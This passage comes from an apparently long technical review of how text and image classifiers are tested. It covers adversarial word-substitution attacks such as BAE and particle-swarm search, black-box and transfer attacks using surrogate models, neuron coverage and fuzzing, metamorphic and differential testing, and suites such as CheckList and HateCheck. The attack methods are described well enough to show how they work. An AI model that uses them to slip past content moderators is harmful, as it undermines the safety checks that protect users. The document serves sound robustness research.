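On one film-review model, ranking words by S alone cut accuracy from 86.55% to 9.64% and replaced 14.38% of the words. The combined ranking cut accuracy to 5.50% and replaced only 3.81%. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of English words, except that it replaces names with other names of the same type. It has no equivalent of TextFooler's sentence check. The version in the TextAttack toolkit has only two constraints, which stop it from changing the same word twice or very common words at all.

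A synonym from a list may not suit the sentence, so *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BERT's suggestions fit the context but can change the meaning, since both "good" and "bad" fit "the food was ___". BAE uses a sentence similarity check to catch such cases.

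BAE gets much of its strength from its ability to insert words as well as replace them. Against a BERT classifier for short film reviews, replacement alone left accuracy at 44.05%, compared with 30.74% for TextFooler. When BAE could either replace a word or insert one beside it, accuracy fell to 20.34%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement did poorly because the attacking model and the target both started out as BERT, so the replacement words barely changed the target's internal representation of the text.

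All these attacks work through the words in a fixed order and never go back to an earlier choice, so they can miss changes that only work together. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, which is too many to try. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds, to search this space.

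Their attack starts with 60 copies of the sentence and changes one random word in each. Each copy's score is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. In each round, the attack may replace words in a copy with words from that copy's best earlier version and from the best version of any copy so far. Some copies also get another random substitution, which helps the search reach new combinations. The search stops when a copy changes the label, or after 20 rounds. Scoring every copy once per round for all 20 rounds would take about 1,200 queries.

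The substitute words come from HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same units as a sense of the other. Zang and colleagues report a success rate of 100% against one film-review model.

### Searching without the model's internals

Apart from HotFlip and the white-box version of TextBugger, the text attacks above need only the model's scores. They can use scores instead of a gradient because changing one word changes the score by roughly the amount the gradient would have predicted. This takes one query for each word or candidate, which is practical for a 20-word review, but testing a picture's 150,528 values one at a time would take that many queries for a single step.

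Attackers can reduce the work by searching over fewer numbers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) use an image generator controlled by only 130 numbers. A search program proposes 22 settings of these numbers at a time, generates the pictures, scores them with the models under test, and uses the best ones to choose the next batch. It stops after at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 pictures. Since the search uses no gradients, gradient masking does not affect it.

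When the system returns only a label, ranking the words is much harder. Removing one word usually doesn't change the label, so most words appear to have no importance. Commercial services may also charge for queries or limit them. An attacker can instead learn from an attack on a model whose internals are available. *White-to-Black* (2019) used HotFlip to produce examples of effective character swaps and trained a second model to predict them. That model can then choose swaps in new texts without calculating gradients.

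### Surrogates and transfer

The surrogate in a transfer attack may learn from the target's answers to a set of queries, or from similar training data. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study that included transfer attacks on hate-speech detectors.

In the three-feature model, an attacker who does not know the weights (2, −3, 1) might have a surrogate with weights (5, −1, 2). These weights are inaccurate, but their signs are all correct, so the attacker computes the same step as with the true weights and flips the target's answer. A surrogate with weights (2, −3, −1) is closer overall but has one wrong sign. The resulting step moves the third feature the wrong way and lowers the target's score by only 0.4, to 0.1, so the attack fails. If the limit on the change were raised to 0.13, the score would drop by 0.52 and the answer would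 flip.

How well an attack transfers from one model to another depends on how closely the harmful directions of change match in the two models, how much the attacker may change the input, and how the target model was trained. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks and networks trained on stronger attacks were more resistant to transferred images.

For text, Jin and colleagues collected altered film reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on two others. WordCNN and WordLSTM are older, simpler networks than BERT. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

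| Reviews altered to fool | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original reviews) | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| WordCNN | – | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| WordLSTM | 74.9 | – | 87.9 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 85.1 | – |

The comparison with the original reviews is rough because the altered reviews are a selected subset. Still, reviews that fooled WordCNN hardly affected BERT. Reviews made for WordLSTM did more damage on average than those made for BERT, so these figures do not support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that texts made to fool the most accurate model transfer best.

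Transfer was much stronger when the task was to judge whether one short sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from between 84.3% and 89.4% on the original texts to between 49.4% and 67.7% on the transferred ones. Li and colleagues found in 2018 that texts made with offline models also fooled several commercial services, and they reported this to the companies.

### How robust are current classifiers?

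The best image classifiers are now much harder to attack than those of 2014, but only if their developers have trained them to resist attacks. Reznik and colleagues selected four that had been trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. On ordinary photographs, the four were 71.0% to 79.7% accurate. Under AutoAttack, with the same limit, their accuracy fell to between 42.2% and 62.3%, and even the strongest lost 17 percentage points.

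*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on both pictures and text reached 68.93% accuracy on pet photographs at the same limit. The test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have lowered the figure.

Such figures also depend on the limit set on changes to the input. Scionis and colleagues found that nearly every defence changed rank under a different limit. On a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the limit was on straight-line distance. A model that withstands slight changes to every pixel may be considerably weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

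In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested compact language models (66 million to 500 million parameters) of the kind that companies train for a single task. The models classified film reviews, news items or software bug reports. Deleting the most important word changed one film-review model's answer in 17.57% of cases. The rate fell to 1.71% after an automatic check removed variants that were unnatural or had changed meaning.

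When a language model removed or toned down the important word instead, an average of 4.63% of the variants across all models and tasks changed the answer and passed the check. The highest rate was 14.42%, for a small model that sorted news items by generating the name of the topic.

These rates are far below TextFooler's, but they don't show that text classifiers have become that much more robust, because TextFooler keeps replacing words until the label flips, while these tests changed only one word. Changing only one word may also be why ranking words by importance mattered less here. Toning down a random word produced 3.91% verified failures, compared with 4.63% for the most important word. Removing each word and measuring the effect, as TextFooler does, was still the best of the ranking methods tested.

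All these attacks look for instability near one input, so they reveal little about inputs that differ more from the seed. Reznik and colleagues showed how much a local search can miss by generating 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asking 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model.

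The method partly guarantees that result, since two models that disagree cannot both be right. But the researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore be stable under small changes and still place the boundary between categories differently than people do.

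An overall success rate can also hide that one kind of error is easier to cause than the other. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real news article as fake, and much harder to make it label a fake one as real. In moderation, the first error would correspond to flagging a harmless post, and the second to missing a violation.

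## Does covering more of a network's neurons find more faults?

The attacks in the previous section each look for a wrong answer near one seed, but they don't show which parts of the model the tests have missed. For ordinary programs, testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. If a bug sits in a branch that only one input value triggers, tests without that value cannot reveal it. Low coverage means that bugs may remain in code the tests never ran, though full coverage does not prove a program correct.

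Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which does the same multiplications and additions for nearly every input. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, the inputs executed 100% of the code every time. Their tool DeepXplore therefore counts neurons, the small units in a network that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test:

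coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) ÷ (number of all neurons)

Here T is the set of tests, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for test x, and t is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons, and they covered 1.5% or less in three large image classifiers.

Suppose a network has four neurons and three tests produce these outputs:

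| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test A covers neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 50%. Test B adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%, and test C adds no more. A coverage figure means little without its threshold, because changing the threshold changes the result. At 0.75, the three tests together cover only 50% of the neurons, and at 0.05 they cover all of them.

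Test C adds nothing to coverage, even though it is the only test that activates neurons 1, 2 and 4 together. Yet Pei and colleagues used rare combinations to motivate their measure. In their example, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. But an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons, so a test suite could reach full coverage without including a face with a red nose.

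### Stricter ways to count

High neuron coverage is also easy to reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites an earlier result in which 25 random pictures of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. Once coverage is close to 100%, it cannot be used to tell a thorough test suite from a mediocre one.

Some stricter criteria measure each neuron's outputs in more detail. K-multisection coverage divides the range of a neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If neuron 1's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 10, the three tests reach three of its ten sections. Boundary coverage instead counts the outputs that fall outside the training range.

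Other criteria cover combinations of neurons. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, proposed four, modelled on a code coverage standard called MC/DC. Under MC/DC, testers must show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. One of the four criteria applies this to a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. The tester needs two inputs such that, from one to the other, both neurons change sign while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign.

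NLC, short for neural coverage, dates from 2023 and measures how much the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together:

NLC = Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|, summed over every pair of neurons in each layer

The covariance, cov, is large when two neurons' outputs rise and fall together, and strongly negative when one rises as the other falls. Each neuron is also paired with itself, which gives its variance. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give the outputs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Both variances are 0.09 and both covariances are −0.09, so their absolute values add up to 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. A third test with outputs (0.5, 0.5) lowers the total to 0.24.

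With code coverage, an extra test can never lower the score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC breaks this principle and that its value can depend on the order of the tests. Both are serious defects for a developer who wants to know whether a test suite has improved.

### The fuzzing loop

Coverage can guide the creation of tests as well as measure them. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the altered inputs that reach something new and alters them again. TensorFuzz applies this to neural networks:

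1. It chooses an input from a collection that at first holds only the seeds. Recent additions have a higher chance of selection.
2. It mutates the input. For an image it adds random noise, and the tester can limit the total change from the seed. For text it deletes, inserts or replaces one random character.
3. It runs the network on the mutant and records the outputs of some of the neurons.
4. If the mutant produces new coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.
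5. If the mutant meets the tester's failure condition, for instance because two versions of a model disagree about it, the fuzzer reports it as a failing test.

In the fourth step, TensorFuzz compares a mutant's list of neuron outputs with the lists stored for inputs already in the collection, and counts the mutant as new if its list is far enough from the nearest stored one. This is different from neuron coverage in the DeepXplore sense. Odena and Goodfellow found that tracking only the network's final scores, or the layer just before them, often worked well.

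They tested the fuzzer on a digit classifier with a deliberate flaw in its arithmetic, which could make it produce "not a number" instead of a score. No picture in the standard dataset triggered the flaw. In all ten of its runs, the fuzzer found an input that triggered it, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

In a second experiment, they reduced the precision of a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test pictures, but for 70% of the pictures the fuzzer started from, it found a similar picture on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. The third experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search got it to produce one.

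These are good results for coverage guidance, but it was compared only with random search. A gradient method would have been a stronger baseline for finding disagreements between two models.

DeepHunter uses a similar loop with the finer per-neuron criteria and, according to *RobOT*, picks its seeds at random.

Evolutionary search instead keeps the mutants that come closest to a failure, then mutates or combines them. The genetic and particle swarm attacks on text work this way. Suppose the umbrella filter gives an advertisement a score of 0.95. One mutant scores 0.80 but activates no new neurons, and another scores 0.94 and activates several. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep the second mutant for its new neurons, whereas evolutionary search would keep the first for its lower score.

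An evolutionary search needs a measure of progress. The "not a number" flaw has none, because an ordinary score is not measurably close to "not a number". Odena and Goodfellow make the same point about gradient methods. Coverage is more useful for faults like this one, where progress can't be measured.

### The dispute over coverage

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that tests are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. DeepXplore seemed to support this, as it found thousands of errors with tests that covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random tests and 33.2% more than adversarial ones.

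But DeepXplore searches for two things at once. It changes the input x to maximise

Σₖ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ out(n, x)

Each F is the probability that one model gives to the seed's original label. The search tries to lower this probability for model j and keep it high for the other models k, so that the models disagree. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The errors could therefore come mostly from the search for disagreement rather than from coverage.

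Setting λ₂ to zero switches the coverage goal off, and Pei and colleagues tried this in three runs on 2,000 handwritten digits each:

| Run | Disagreements, coverage off | Disagreements, coverage on | Average change to the picture, off | Average change to the picture, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, while neuron coverage rose by just over one percentage point. Pei and colleagues reply that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, since many can have the same cause, and that the coverage goal made the pictures more diverse. The first point is fair, but they measured diversity by how far the pictures moved from their seeds, a distance that would also rise if every picture changed more in the same way.

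*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults attributed to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial inputs throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, but very few natural inputs. A test that reaches a new section of that space may therefore be unlike any input the model will receive in use. Another study found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

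Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, doubted that raising neuron coverage is a sensible goal. In their experiments, higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and to test inputs that were less natural. It also made the model's wrong answers cluster more on particular labels.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation directly with gradient attacks. A later replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that gradient attacks exposed more failures. Tests that raised coverage were also no better for retraining a model.

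One likely reason is that the analogy between covering neurons and covering code is weak. A bug can go unnoticed in a line of code that no test runs, but a neuron with a low output has still taken part in the calculation. A wrong answer also usually comes from many weights acting together, so there may be no faulty neuron to find.

The best argument for coverage is that it measures how varied a test suite is. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that a picture activated about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two pictures of different digits. Coverage should therefore rise when a suite includes more kinds of input, whether or not any of them makes the model fail.

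### Does it work for language models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, including BERT and Llama. Its introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but its description of the experiments lists six of each.

The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added copies that DeepWordBug, TextFooler or TextBugger had altered so that the model got them wrong. This raised one version of boundary coverage on BERT from about 50% to between 66% and 70%. On its own, that increase looks like strong evidence that coverage detects errors.

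However, any new text might raise coverage, so Ren and colleagues also added altered texts that the model still classified correctly. In BERT-type models, these noisy texts raised the same measure by an average of 19.3 percentage points, and the misclassified texts raised it by 19.8. Across all criteria and model types, the abstract gives the extra coverage from misclassified texts over noisy ones as 0.32%, and the running text also gives 0.28%. The gap averages about 0.23 percentage points across the 33 pairs of figures in the results table.

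The gap is tiny but probably not all due to chance, since 16 of the 26 testable comparisons were statistically significant. In models that only generate text, such as Llama, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with misclassified texts and 1.9 points with noisy ones. Even so, a developer who sees coverage rise learns almost nothing about whether the new tests reveal errors.

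Coverage tracked diversity much better. Ren and colleagues made two narrow test suites, one larger than the other, each by taking a small sample of the original texts and adding slightly altered copies. If coverage reflects diversity, it should be highest for the original texts, lower for the larger narrow suite and lowest for the smaller one. For classification tasks, coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting. Most of the exceptions involved NLC and its variant NLC+, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that the score was already near its maximum.

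A second test compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations.

These are easy tests, because the suites differed greatly in variety. Ren and colleagues also took the design of the first test from the original NLC study, and Kim and colleagues question how that study decided which test suites should score higher. If the texts already have category labels, a developer can check the balance between categories by counting the texts in each. Coverage would be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to pay people to label.

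The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer made 10,000 mutants from 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The table shows how many mutants were adversarial, meaning they changed the model's answer, and how much time the guidance took.

| Guidance | Adversarial mutants out of 10,000 | Time for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
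| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage, both ends of the range | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Boundary coverage, upper end only | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Combining all three criteria raised the yield from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but none of the paper's results match that number. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 adversarial mutants, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

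The combined relative gain is 29%, which would be worth having. But the guided fuzzer puts promising mutants back into its collection, so later mutants can carry several changes, while the random baseline appears to alter only the original texts. Some of the gain may come from these larger changes, which are also more likely to alter a text's meaning. It's also unclear whether guided fuzzing would still do better if random mutation had the extra 265 seconds to produce more mutants.

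Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the words or word pieces in a text. If a neuron outputs 1.0 for one word in a 20-word post and zero for the rest, its average is 0.05, which is below all the thresholds they used. In content moderation, this coverage measure could therefore miss a neuron's strong reaction to a single offensive word.

### Commercial moderation services

Outside testers cannot compute neuron coverage for a commercial moderation service because they would need the output of every neuron for every test, and the service returns only a decision or a few category scores. Ren and colleagues studied only open models for the same reason. A company could measure neuron coverage on its own model, but the result would leave out the word lists and written rules used around the model. Ordinary code coverage still makes sense for those.

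If a tester measures coverage on a surrogate model instead, higher coverage does not show that the tests exercise more of the real service, because the surrogate has different neurons.

The nearest substitute might be to borrow TensorFuzz's idea of novelty and keep the mutants that produce an unusual combination of category scores. TensorFuzz often worked well with only a network's final scores, so this seems worth trying on services that return scores for many categories. It would show how varied the service's answers are, but a tester would still need a way to tell which are wrong.

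## How can a test show an error when nobody has labelled the answer?

Without labels, a tester can compare the software's answers to two related inputs, or compare its answer with another system's answer to the same input. A tester can also build inputs from sentence templates for which the right answer is known in advance, or have people and language models write inputs meant to make the software fail.

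### Metamorphic testing

To write a metamorphic relation formally, the tester chooses a change T, applies it to a seed x, and runs the software f on both versions. A rule R must then hold between the two answers:

R( f(x), f(T(x)) ) for every suitable seed x

If the rule fails for some seed, at least one of the two answers is wrong, provided the rule is sound. Ahuja and colleagues point out that both may be wrong. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) classifies metamorphic relations as a kind of "pseudo oracle".

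In the simplest relations the answer must stay the same, as when DeepTest expects the steering angle to hold in different weather or lighting. Two slightly different angles can both be safe, so a practical version needs a tolerance ε:

|θ(T(x)) − θ(x)| ≤ ε

where θ is the steering angle. A similar rule for speed would be a mistake, because a careful driver slows down in the rain.

Other relations require the answer to change in a known way. Suppose a driving system counts the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. If the tester pastes a pedestrian into an empty part of the road, the count N must rise:

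N(T(x)) > N(x)

When a tester flips a picture left to right, the system's box around a car must move to the mirrored position, which the tester can calculate exactly without knowing where the car really is. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and the box runs from pixel 100 to pixel 220, it must run from 420 to 540 after the flip.

Sun and Zhou tested machine translation this way in 2018, without human assessors or reference translations, according to *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020). For example, a tester might change "Anna" to "Peter" in "Anna sold an umbrella" and expect the rest of the translation to stay the same. That works for French, but in Polish the verb's form depends on the seller's gender, so a correct translation would break the rule and cause a false alarm.

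Metamorphic relations have found real bugs. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) cites a study by Murphy and colleagues in which six relations exposed bugs in three machine learning tools. In another study, which Ahuja and colleagues cite, some relations for image classifiers caught 71% of implementation bugs on average. Implementation bugs are mistakes in program code, so the figure may not apply to mistakes a model has learned from its data.

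A relation also stops being sound if the change is too large, for example if a digit is rotated so far that it becomes unreadable. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, a network that had also trained on rotated digits got 98.5% right at the strongest rotation. The rotated pictures must still have contained enough information, so most of the original classifier's failures there were probably real errors. The failures at the largest shift are more doubtful. Accuracy was 17.0% without special training and only 86.8% with it, perhaps because some digits had moved partly out of the picture.

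Metamorphic testing is good at exposing inconsistency, but it can miss consistent errors. A filter that lets every message through satisfies any relation that requires the output to stay the same. A relation that requires the output to change could expose this filter. For example, if the filter returns a score, adding an umbrella advertisement to a harmless greeting should raise that score.

### Differential testing

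Differential testing, which DeepXplore uses, treats disagreement between systems on the same input as a sign of error. This works only if the task has one right answer. It does not depend on a relation between different inputs, so it can expose a filter that is wrong every time, as long as another filter gets the same messages right.

Errors that the systems share escape. Suppose two filters can only flag a message or let it pass. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

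share of disagreements = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of messages that both get wrong. If each filter is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, b is 1% and they disagree on 18% of messages. By examining every disagreement, the tester finds nine-tenths of each filter's errors. If b is 8%, they disagree on only 4%, and 80% of each filter's errors stay hidden. Such overlap is likely when two models have learned from the same data or started from the same pretrained model.

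The tester also has to work out which system is wrong. A majority vote among three or more systems takes little effort, but it identifies the wrong one whenever a single correct system is outnumbered. For moderation services, a disagreement may not be an error, because two companies can apply different policies to the same post.

### CheckList's three kinds of test

In both of these methods, a tester can run thousands of inputs without knowing what the software should be able to do. In the CheckList framework from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), testers instead start by listing the language skills that a task needs, such as understanding negation, and then write up to three kinds of test for each skill.

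A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, which compare the answers before and after the change, so they work on unlabelled text.

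Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with the research models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives failure rates in per cent for one test of each kind.

| Test | Expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
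| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | No change | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add "You are lame." to such a tweet | Score does not rise by more than 0.1 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These results are old, but they show that two models with similar overall accuracy can perform very differently on one kind of sentence. BERT was 92.7% accurate on a standard test set and RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate, but BERT failed about twelve times as often as RoBERTa on sentences that take back a negative opinion at the end.

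Testers can produce many such sentences from a template like "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words to fill a gap, and the tester then sorts them. For "I really ___ the flight", its suggestions included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret".

A failure can also reflect the tester's expectations. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with plain neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds, but BERT had been trained only on reviews labelled positive or negative, so its training had not taught it to place neutral sentences in that range.

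CheckList can reveal a missing skill even when the software's answers are perfectly consistent, but only if someone thinks to test for that skill. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs, so its list of skills seems to help people think of more tests.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (2020), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, is a suite of 29 tests for hate speech detectors, with 3,728 cases in all. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 people at non-governmental organisations. Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. A threat stays hateful and "We are a group of [IDENTITY]" stays harmless whichever group fills the slot, so a person has to label each template only once.

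Eighteen of the tests cover different forms of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. Many of them form natural pairs:

| Hateful text | Similar harmless text |
|---|---|
| Attacks a group using swear words | Swears about something else, such as Mondays |
| Negates something positive about a group | Negates something hateful about a group |
| Uses a slur against a group | Uses a slur that members of the group have reclaimed |
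| Insults a group | Quotes such an insult in order to condemn it |
| Expresses disgust at a group | Expresses disgust at a thing ("I really can't stand cauliflower.") |

A detector that only looks for offensive words will do well on the left-hand column and badly on the right. Google's Perspective, the best of the four models in the original tests, behaved roughly this way. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) gives its accuracy as 90% on hateful cases and 48% on harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 77%, only eight percentage points higher than software that flagged everything would score, because 69% of the cases are hateful.

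Hartmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they audited Perspective on largely implicit hate speech. It missed most of the hate speech and rarely flagged harmless texts. Different thresholds and versions of the service may explain part of the difference. But reliance on offensive words could produce both patterns, since implicit hate speech often contains none.

Newer language models have had similar trouble with HateCheck. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three of them with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the results. On statements that quote hate to condemn it, Llama-3 was wrong 93.8% of the time, Flan-T5 84.8% and Mistral 76.6%. Llama-3's main fault was over-moderation, since the nine tests on which it did worst all consist of harmless text. By contrast, nine of Mistral's twelve worst tests consist of hateful text that it missed.

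These figures also show how much differential testing can miss. On the quoted statements, Llama-3 was right 6.2% of the time, Flan-T5 15.2% and Mistral 23.4%. Even if no two models were right about the same statement, at least one would be right on only 44.8% of them. All three would flag the other 55% even though they are harmless, so a tester would have no disagreement to examine.

A good HateCheck score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Vidgen and colleagues say a good score indicates that a model lacks particular weaknesses but does not establish general strengths. It is even weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, found that such training led to overfitting. What the model learned carried over mostly to tests of the same class, and its performance on other hate speech data fell.

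### HateCheck in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It omits reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also adapts the spelling tests to the Arabic and Chinese scripts. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

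*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 templates, and native speakers corrected the results. Local experts consulted each country's laws to suggest which groups to include, so the Thai tests cover vulnerable workers and the Vietnamese tests cover people living with HIV.

Three native speakers read each of 16,415 cases to check whether the templates' labels still held after translation. A case passed only if all three agreed with the label and none of them found the case unnatural or dependent on missing context. The text reports that 13,579 cases passed, or 83%, though a summary table gives an average of 89%. By either figure, some templates produced unusable test cases after translation.

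Most of the models Ng and colleagues tested recognised direct threats and slurs. They did worst on statements that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also struggled with negated hateful statements. The weakness that HateCheck exposes in English evidently occurs in other languages too.

### People who try to fool the model

Template sentences are short and predictable, so a detector can classify all of them correctly and still fail on what people write. Vidgen and colleagues had 20 trained annotators write texts to fool a hate speech detector, then retrained the detector on those texts and repeated the process. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries.

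In the first round, annotators could try anything and saw at once whether the detector had made a mistake. From the second round on, half of the entries were small rewrites that reversed the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an attack from a group of people to the local council. In the last two rounds, annotators also took inspiration from real hateful content online.

Each author labelled their own entry, and other annotators checked the label. In the second round, three to five people checked every original entry that had fooled the detector, and experts settled disputed cases. Human judgement therefore substitutes for an existing label, but people spend their effort on texts that are likely to expose an error.

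The share of entries that fooled the detector was 54.7% in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. That decline probably understates the detector's improvement, because the annotators were also getting better at finding weaknesses. Across the rounds with detailed labels, explicit threats fooled the detector 18.2% of the time and subtle abuse 46.4%.

The last detector also scored 95% on HateCheck. The detector's annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck, so the two are not fully independent. Even so, a model that passed nearly all the template tests got more than a quarter of the purpose-written texts wrong.

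Human testers can find faults that nobody had listed beforehand, but a detector trained on a small team's entries may learn that team's habits. After the second round, the detector did well on new entries by annotators whose work it had trained on and much worse on entries by others. The annotators also agreed less often as the texts became subtler. Their agreement on original entries fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When people disagree that much, some apparent errors will be matters of opinion.

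### Tests written by language models

A language model can write tests much faster than people can, but it does not always write what the tester asked for. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate 5,874 new messages for 24 of HateCheck's tests. A second model then checked whether each message fitted its test. If the test called for a negated hateful statement, the second model first checked that the message contained a negation. The program then removed the negating words, and the second model checked that the remainder was hateful. "Umbrellas are not useless" would pass a similar test for insults, because deleting "not" leaves the insult "Umbrellas are useless".

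This filter left 4,731 messages. People checked part of the data and agreed with the intended label for 92.65% of the filtered messages in it, and an expert judged that 88.57% fitted the intended test. If the people who checked the labels were right, a perfect detector would score only about 93% on those messages.

The new tests exposed faults that the templates had missed. The detector HateBERT did worse on the new tests than on the templates for 10 of the 13 kinds of hateful text, by up to 30 percentage points. HateBERT appeared to depend on slurs and swear words, which GPT-3.5 often left out of the hateful messages it wrote. For harmless text the templates were usually harder, so neither set could replace the other.

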